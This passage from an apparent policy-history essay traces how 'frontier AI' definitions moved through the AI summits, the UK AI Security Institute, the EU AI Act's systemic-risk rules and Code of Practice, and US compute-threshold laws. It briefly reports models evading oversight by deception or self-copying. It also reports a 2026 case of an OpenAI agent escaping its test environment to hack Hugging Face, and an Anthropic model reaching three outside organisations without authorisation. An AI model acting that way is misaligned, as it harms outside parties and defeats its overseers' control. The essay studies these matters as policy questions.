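Yet governments and companies were more specific about severe harm in Seoul than at any of the other summits. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) also includes the ministers' statement from the second day. The ministers said a model could create severe risks by helping non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Both capabilities were among the four dangerous ones in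 the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, but the ministers did not list the other two, cyberattacks and persuasive disinformation. They also planned to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. China took part in the talks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but did not sign.

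Sixteen companies, including the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of a database of AI policy documents, sets out the procedure:

1. A company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them, and explains how it chose them.
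3. It describes the measures that will keep the risks below those thresholds, such as changing the model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft.
4. It continues development and deployment only if the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. In the extreme case it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework along these lines before the Paris summit. Anthropic had published a policy with the same basic structure in September 2023, so this was another solution that specialists already had ready. The commitments brought the implied remedy much closer to something an outsider could check. But they were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". A company that set high thresholds could keep its promise without changing much. More organisations still agreed to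 join, and the British government had added them to its list by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

### Paris and New Delhi

The French hosts changed the purpose of the event as well as its name. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) prioritizes access to AI, open models, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. The signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety and "noted" the voluntary commitments, but did not mention frontier AI, catastrophe or the thresholds the Seoul ministers had planned. They promised to keep addressing only one specific risk, the risk to the integrity of information.

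The United States did not sign, and its vice president, JD Vance, had criticised the focus on safety in a speech at the summit. Britain, which had started the series, did not sign either. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reports the British government's complaint that the text lacked "practical clarity". Because the document no longer contained the frontier framing, declining to sign did not amount to rejecting that framing, and China's signature did not mean that China had accepted it.

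In New Delhi a year later, more governments signed a less demanding declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) points out that it contained no concrete commitments. The version in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". The Bletchley Declaration's signatories had called deepening their understanding of AI's potential risks "especially urgent". In a similar sentence, the New Delhi signatories agreed that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects" remained "important".

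"Frontier" did appear elsewhere at the summit. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'* (2026) describes a set of "New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments", the first of which is about data on how people use AI. Such data is useful for labour policy but has little to do with weapons or loss of control, the harms earlier associated with the term.

The frontier framing dominated the first summit's declaration, shared the second with other goals and was gone by the third. But the declarations are a poor measure of whether the framing lasted, because each host picks a theme and a new host has a reason to pick a different one. The Seoul commitments applied to companies regardless of who hosted the next summit, and Britain also had a permanent institute.

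### From "safety" to "security"

Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, with Hogarth as chair. Labour won the general election in July 2024. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its work on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and an agreement with Anthropic on economic opportunities.

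Computing saw the change as a sign that Britain was following the United States towards less regulation, and reported that the institute would drop its work on bias and free speech. That would be a loss for people who wanted government scientists to study discrimination. The change also brought the institute's focus closer to the narrow range of harms in the July 2023 paper. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* reports Hogarth's comment that the focus had been on security "from the start". As the institute's chair, Hogarth had an interest in claiming continuity, but the claim fits the government's priorities for Bletchley, which were misuse and loss of control.

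Kyle kept loss of control in the institute's stated mission, although it was the more likely of the two to disappear under the new name, since "security" suggests an enemy. In a written statement on 24 February, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, he cited the International AI Safety Report and said risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The emphasis had still shifted towards intentional harm. The security label may also have made the work easier for ministers to defend. In the US documents that Schiff studied, misuse by hostile actors counted as a traditional concern of government.

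Access to politicians does not explain this continuity very well. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Keir Starmer, Sunak's successor, also spoke privately with Clifford and with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Ministers heard from Hassabis about growth and a more productive state, and Kyle spoke of a "£45bn jackpot" for the public sector. Some of the same people still had access to the prime minister, but the discussion was now about how to spread AI through government, while the institute kept testing models.

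### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, found shortly beforehand that AI was not one of his priorities. By September he was proposing to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to broker a global agreement, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called for a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

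- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute had supplied much of the problem definition. Its director and research director wrote to Burnham on 29 November that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The institute also had indicators of a kind that nobody had in 2023. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham said AI tools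 seemed to have enabled, served as a focusing event. Burnham asked the institute to publish draft international standards before the next G20 meeting, so the officials who described the danger were also writing part of the remedy.

Most of the 2023 definition is recognisable in this proposal. Burnham used "frontier AI" as an ordinary term, without explaining it. Loss of control, one of two causes of harm at Bletchley, had become the main one. The remedy was still testing, disclosure and outside checks, without licences. Burnham also shared Sunak's preference for diplomacy over legislation. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants common international safeguards before it introduces a domestic AI law.

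A Labour prime minister who had shown little interest in AI thus took up the central concern of a Conservative predecessor's summit. This is better evidence that the framing lasted than a repeat by Sunak would have been, but weaker than adoption by an opponent or a foreign government, because Burnham's briefing came from the institute that Sunak had founded. The technology had also changed. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes Burnham as saying that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", and the same news might have alarmed a government even if the Bletchley summit had never happened. Burnham did inherit from 2023 a staff of specialists and a vocabulary that other governments had already signed up to.

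It is uncertain whether the United States and China will sign another summit text. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both countries on board. Each has signed the government texts from three of the four summits, but the Bletchley Declaration is the only text about loss of control that both have signed.

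## "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

Five weeks after signing the non-binding Bletchley summit declaration, the European Union agreed on a law with enforceable duties for the developers of the most capable models. Its negotiators avoided the term "frontier AI" and wrote instead of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's original proposal had used neither "general-purpose AI" nor "systemic risk" to define a category.

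### A law about uses

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act classified AI by its use. It would ban a few practices, regulate "high-risk" uses strictly and require transparency about some others. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) reports that the Commission expected high-risk uses to make up 5% to 15% of AI applications. Most duties would fall on the company that built a finished system for a stated purpose, while a company that supplied a pre-trained model for the system would only have to cooperate.

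A model with hundreds of possible uses did not fit this scheme well. In its *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021), the Future of Life Institute asked for a complete risk assessment of each system "rather than classifying entire systems by a single use". Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also responded to the consultation, in Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues' *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (2021). People concerned with catastrophic risk were commenting on the proposal more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

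In November 2021, Slovenia was chairing the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. It proposed excluding general-purpose systems from the Act. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes Slovenia's reasoning that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Under the proposal, the Act would apply only when somebody put one to a high-risk use.

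Opponents of the exclusion had varied interests. ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, argued that small companies would have to make other people's models comply with the law and might be unable to. Open Future's *Ada Lovelace publishes expert opinion on regulating AI in Europe* (2022) reports that the legal scholar Lilian Edwards criticised the Slovenian approach in an opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take On General Purpose AI* called the original omission a major loophole. In June 2022, a fellow of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and a Future of Life Institute researcher jointly argued against the exclusion in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022).

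The most detailed proposal was the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which drafted articles requiring developers to assess foreseeable misuse and submit to outside checks before release. The institute is known for its work on catastrophic risk, but its examples were anti-Muslim bias, leaked personal data and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. It also repeated ALLAI's point about small companies. The term "general-purpose AI" therefore gained support as a way to address ordinary harms and an unfair division of work, before anyone attached a special category of extreme risk to it.

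In December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, the governments in the Council made a partial concession. They agreed to extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but postponed the details. A developer could still avoid these requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

### The bargain of December 2023

The European Parliament was working more slowly, so it had time to respond to ChatGPT. In June 2023 it voted to make developers of all foundation models identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would have to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of generative models would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted material they had used.

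Some people who were worried about global risks from AI thought this draft was poorly targeted. *The EU AI Act needs a definition of high-risk foundation models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that the draft would kill European start-ups and open-source projects, and asked for a definition that singled out the dangerous models.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for foundation models out of the law. They argued in a joint paper that the risks came from applications of AI rather than the technology itself, which was the logic of the 2021 proposal. They suggested "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany had promising developers of their own, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, which had lobbied against strict rules for models.

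Negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have documentation and copyright duties, but only those in an upper tier would have to manage systemic risks. Kutterer traces the two tiers to the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law that imposes heavier duties on the largest online platforms. The three governments had wanted codes in place of legal duties, but the codes became a way to comply with those duties.

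The upper tier's name was among the last details to be settled. At a Science Media Center briefing the day before the deal (*Transkript AI Act SMC Press Briefing*, 2023), a speaker called the models either "High Impact Foundation Models" or "Foundation Models with systemic risk". Kutterer suspects that the rush to finish, the public argument about existential risk and the example of the Digital Services Act all influenced the outcome. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

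### How a model comes to have systemic risk

In the final text, Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The British government had used nearly the same formula for frontier AI in October 2023. EU negotiators left out the word "frontier" but adopted its meaning, which depends on what the most advanced models can do.

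*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the third definition, in Article 3(65). A systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread "at scale across the value chain", from a model into the products that other companies build on it. In the December 2023 draft that Kutterer describes, a risk needed both reach and harmful effects, but the final text requires only one of them. Unlike some US state laws, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

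Classification works as follows:

1. The developer checks whether its model has high-impact capabilities. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy, provides for benchmarks and other technical tools. It also contains a presumption that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, a figure that people have disputed ever since.
2. If the model meets the test, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, according to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024).
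3. The developer can use the notification to argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands.
4. The Commission can also designate a model that no developer has notified, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in the first step.

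Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation by the Commission: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach among businesses and the number of registered end users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach is a natural measure for a platform, but it is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

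All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Models with systemic risk lose those exemptions, and their developers have four extra duties:

- They evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave.
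- They assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- They track serious incidents and report them.
- They protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

These duties resemble the standards that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed in July 2023, without the licences.

The Act's definitions are close to circular. A model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and a systemic risk is one specific to those capabilities. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* calls the definition of systemic risk "somewhat tautological". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) tries to resolve this by reading the articles together. It argues that advanced capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, since a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might pose no systemic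 risk. This reading fits the developer's right to object, but the wording of Article 51 seems to make capabilities sufficient.

The word "specific" is harder to interpret. If it means that a type of risk exists only in the most advanced models, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Almost every risk would qualify if the word covered any risk from abilities that advanced models happen to have, such as writing text. Hacker and colleagues choose a reading in between, in which a risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. For example, an old and a new model might both give some help to a person trying to make a biological weapon, but the risk is systemic if the new one helps much more. Under this reading, a serious harm that old and new models cause equally, such as discrimination in hiring, may not count.

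The term "general-purpose" may also exclude some dangerous models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that ESM3, a model trained on proteins, meets or exceeds many of the criteria the Act associates with systemic risk, but that it is unclear whether a biological model has enough "generality" to count as general-purpose. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow scientific tools out of their definition, whereas the gap in the EU's looks more like an accident of drafting.

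### Three meanings of "systemic"

Financial regulators used "systemic risk" long before AI legislators did. In a bank run, one bank's failure makes depositors and lenders doubt others, which may then fail too. Hacker and colleagues quote a well-known definition by Kaufman and Scott, "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". A 1998 EU directive aimed to reduce systemic risks in payment systems, and the concept became much more prominent in EU financial law after the 2008 crisis.

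The DSA lists four groups of systemic risk that very large platforms and search engines must assess, but it gives no single definition. The groups are illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, civic debate and public security; and harm to public health, minors and victims of gender-based violence. The AI Act changed the term's meaning again. A Commission explanation, apparently reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), describes systemic risks as "risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced" models.

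| | Finance | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Links between institutions | The design and use of a very large service | The capabilities of an advanced model |
| How harm spreads | One failure causes losses at other institutions | Content spreads among users | A model's abilities or flaws pass into products built on it |
| What suffers | The financial system and the wider economy | Rights, elections, health and public debate | Health, safety, security, rights and society |
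| Main test for coverage | Varies by institution | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Capabilities that match the most advanced models |

Borrowing the term had political advantages. EU officials already had laws, staff and procedures for systemic risks, so the upper tier looked like an extension of existing policy. Legislators could also support the term without believing that AI might cause human extinction. One who worried about engineered pandemics and another who worried about discrimination could both vote for it without settling their disagreement, a point Weiss made about laws in general.

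The Act mostly lost the idea of contagion. If hundreds of banks used the same cheap model to approve loans, it could make the same mistake everywhere at once. A financial regulator would recognise the danger, but the model might be too weak to fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues also point to agents from different companies that interact badly, a risk that no developer can find by testing one model. They concede that legislators may have good reasons to regulate only the most advanced models, such as sparing small companies, but they object that the Act presents this choice about coverage as a fact about where systemic risk comes from.

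Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the phrase stands in for not knowing what the models will do. Economists can study the crisis of 2008, whereas most systemic risks from AI are still speculative. Carey argues that the Act therefore leaves much of the definition to the companies it regulates. That is a fair account of the text of 2024, but outside experts did a good deal of the defining in the following year. (The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic risks" in yet another sense, for broad effects on society such as those on jobs.)

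### The Code of Practice

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) could support very different lists of risks. A 2024 taxonomy by Risto Uuk and colleagues lists 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, grouped the risks mentioned in the Act into four categories: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety (including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks), and harmful bias and discrimination.

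The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, also has a list of four, but it is quite different. Developers who sign the chapter on safety and security must always assess these "specified" systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from helping people to make or use such weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a model
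- cyber offence, from making attacks on computer systems easier or more powerful
- harmful manipulation, from influencing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

The Commission had appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures to reduce them, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the group on companies' internal governance. Markus Anderljung was one of Schaake's vice-chairs.

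The Code's four risks correspond closely to the four dangerous capabilities in the July 2023 paper that Anderljung led. Ministers in Seoul had kept only two of those capabilities. Anderljung and Bengio were among the Code's drafters, which gave AI safety research an unusually direct route into EU rules. But the four risks may not have come from Anderljung, since other researchers and companies used similar lists by 2025, and the Act's own recital on systemic risk mentions weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control.

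The same recital mentions democratic processes and discriminatory content, which received much less attention in the Code. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension during the drafting between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and people who gave equal weight to fundamental rights. A broader list would have covered harms that already affect many people, but it would have made compliance costs harder to predict. An appendix to the Code does name fundamental rights as one of five types of risk to consider, and developers must follow a process to identify risks beyond the specified four. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will lead companies to examine discrimination or false information in practice.

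Rights groups had objected before the text was final. The third draft, in March 2025, made it optional to assess several risks to rights and democracy, and Reporters Without Borders then left the process. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained that the drafters were making the law's requirements voluntary.

Industry had the opposite complaint. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers extreme risks, and criticised the rest, especially on copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code. Several of the signatories had already promised similar safety frameworks in Seoul, which helps explain why they accepted the safety and security chapter.

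### What changed in 2026

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models by two years. European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules, which were the core of the 2021 proposal. They will now apply from December 2027 to systems classified by their use and from August 2028 to those in regulated products. The amendments did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models, which legislators had added last and which have applied since August 2025.

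The Commission's copy of the Act as amended marks no change to Article 51, so the compute presumption and the tests for systemic risk are the same as in 2024. This is better evidence that they have survived than if the law had simply been left alone, because legislators had reopened it under pressure from industry and chosen what to postpone. They did remove the need for the Commission to approve the Code formally through an implementing act. The amendments also clarify that following the Code does not create a legal presumption of conformity, contrary to what Hacker and colleagues had written.

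The same amendments banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Hacker and colleagues had cited such "nudification" as an example to show that models far from the frontier can cause severe harm. Legislators addressed this harm by banning the use, without changing the definition of systemic risk.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

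Two incidents that summer tested the new powers early. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

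The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them and describes two sets of questions, one on the safety of the most advanced models and one on copyright and transparency. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

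In October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the two companies had volunteered documents but the office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates developers who place models on the EU market, whereas the OpenAI agent broke out during a test.

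## Training-compute thresholds as a definition that travels

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. American legislators have mostly set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. They have copied that threshold from one measure to the next with little change, even after Donald Trump revoked the executive order that first gave it legal force.

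### Counting the operations

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developer trains it to predict text, which software first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). For every token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues therefore used this approximation:

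training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is six times the European threshold but 60% of the American one, so the company would have the EU's extra duties but fall outside a law that starts at 10^26 operations. A model of the same size would need to be trained on about 33 trillion tokens to cross the higher threshold.

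The approximation works well when developers publish the inputs. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The approximation gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure listed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice and the length of the training run. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40% of that, would take about 87 days to perform 6 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI used this method to estimate GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

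Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula should count only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25, but the chips never performed most of those operations.

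Lawmakers also have to say what counts as training. California's SB 53 includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. It counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching from one kind of arithmetic to the other. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties, as a rule of thumb, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

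### Why the number is easy to copy

A developer has to book chips and budget for a large training run months ahead, so it knows roughly how many operations it will use before it starts. Nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities until it exists. A count of operations therefore avoids the practical flaw in the danger-based definition that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in July 2023. They also mentioned a "simple approach" of this kind in their paper and gave 10^26 FLOP as an example.

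A developer can also check the count easily, because it pays for the chips and keeps records. Outsiders often have to estimate it. Many companies no longer publish the size of their models or training data, so Epoch AI often infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025, below the American line, while CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules that runs to June 2026, places the same model above it. A regulator who can demand the company's records doesn't have to guess, but journalists and researchers usually cannot tell whether a developer near the line has classified its model honestly.

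The main political advantage of a compute threshold is that legislators can adopt it without agreeing on what is dangerous, because the number doesn't specify a harm, who is responsible for it or how to remedy it. The Biden administration used the same threshold, 10^26 operations, for two different purposes. In October 2023, the threshold determined which developers had to report to the government on safety, mainly out of concern about accidents and misuse. In January 2025, the administration used it again in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls, to identify the "controlled models" whose weights companies could not freely send abroad. The concern there was losing a strategic advantage to other countries.

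### The route of the two numbers

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. This threshold was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set more detailed technical conditions. The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but none of the state measures that followed kept it. The lower threshold would have covered ESM3, the protein model that fits the EU's categories awkwardly, since its developer reported about 10^24 FLOP.

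No model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. The first that Epoch AI knows of was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the main threshold applied to no released model while it was in force. The Biden administration had aimed it at the next generation of models, as Anderljung and colleagues had recommended.

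The EU settled on its lower threshold of 10^25 operations less than six weeks after the order. The Commission explained that this would capture the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The European threshold was therefore low enough to cover existing models, whereas the American one was set above them, although both used the same kind of test.

| Measure | What became of it | Compute line | Added test |
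|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Over 10^26; over 10^23 for mainly biological data | None |
| EU AI Act | Agreed December 2023, in force | Over 10^25 for the presumption of systemic risk | None, but the Commission can designate smaller models |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Over 10^26; at least 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Compute cost over $100 million; over $10 million for fine-tuning |
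| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Over 10^26 | Developer's revenue over $500 million, for the strictest duties only |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Over 10^26; no line for distilled models | Compute cost over $100 million; over $5 million for distilled models |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | March 2026 | Over 10^26 | Revenue test borrowed from California |
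| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted 2026 | Over 10^26 | Follows California's definition |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026; basis of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July | Over 10^26 in the draft | Follows California's definition |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Leaked October 2026 | Over 10^25, as reported | None reported |

CSIS gives the fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047 as 10^25, but the final bill set it at 3 × 10^25. CSIS also describes SB 53 as covering only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Michelle Lopes Maldonado writes in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, August 2026) that the revenue test applies only to the strictest rules. The wording of the statute supports Maldonado. It defines a "frontier developer" by compute alone, and a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its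 affiliates, also earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but only large ones must write and publish a safety framework.

The main compute threshold stayed the same in all the American laws, but the tests around it changed. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act used training cost as a second test. California then replaced it with the developer's revenue, and New York followed. New York also dropped its separate rule for distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. CSIS thinks legislators added that rule because they were alarmed by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. They may have removed it after realising that a small, capable model made with another technique would have escaped it.

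By the standard used here, who sponsored and signed the later measures is better evidence that the definition has survived than how many measures there are. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047 partly because it focused on the largest models, but a year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold. In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would override state AI laws, and finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, takes its definition of a frontier model from the state laws it would override.

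The European and American thresholds are weaker evidence of independent agreement, partly because some of the same people influenced both. CSIS calls the executive order a reference point for most state bills and a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who were working on their own rules at about the same time. It attributes much of the resemblance between later frameworks to overlapping groups of experts, companies and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice.

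### Anthropic's bill and David Sacks

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said it put an existing company policy framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Most critics thought the bill too weak. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) considers it worse than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, mainly because of its rules on evaluators and on blocking dangerous models.

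David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, made the opposite complaint. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of his 17 October post, in which he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was "still the frontier". He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On 30 November he argued that the rules might protect large laboratories from competition, because they could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms and independent developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

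Sacks is right that a training run of that size is no longer limited to a handful of companies. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that 10^26 operations cost around $100 million in 2023, which implies about $10 million for 10^25, and chips have become cheaper to use since then. "Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration, because most software companies adapt or rent other people's models rather than train their own on this scale.

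A revenue test would address much of Sacks's objection without changing the compute threshold. Anthropic supported that approach when it endorsed SB 53, praising the bill for focusing on large developers and sparing start-ups unnecessary burdens.

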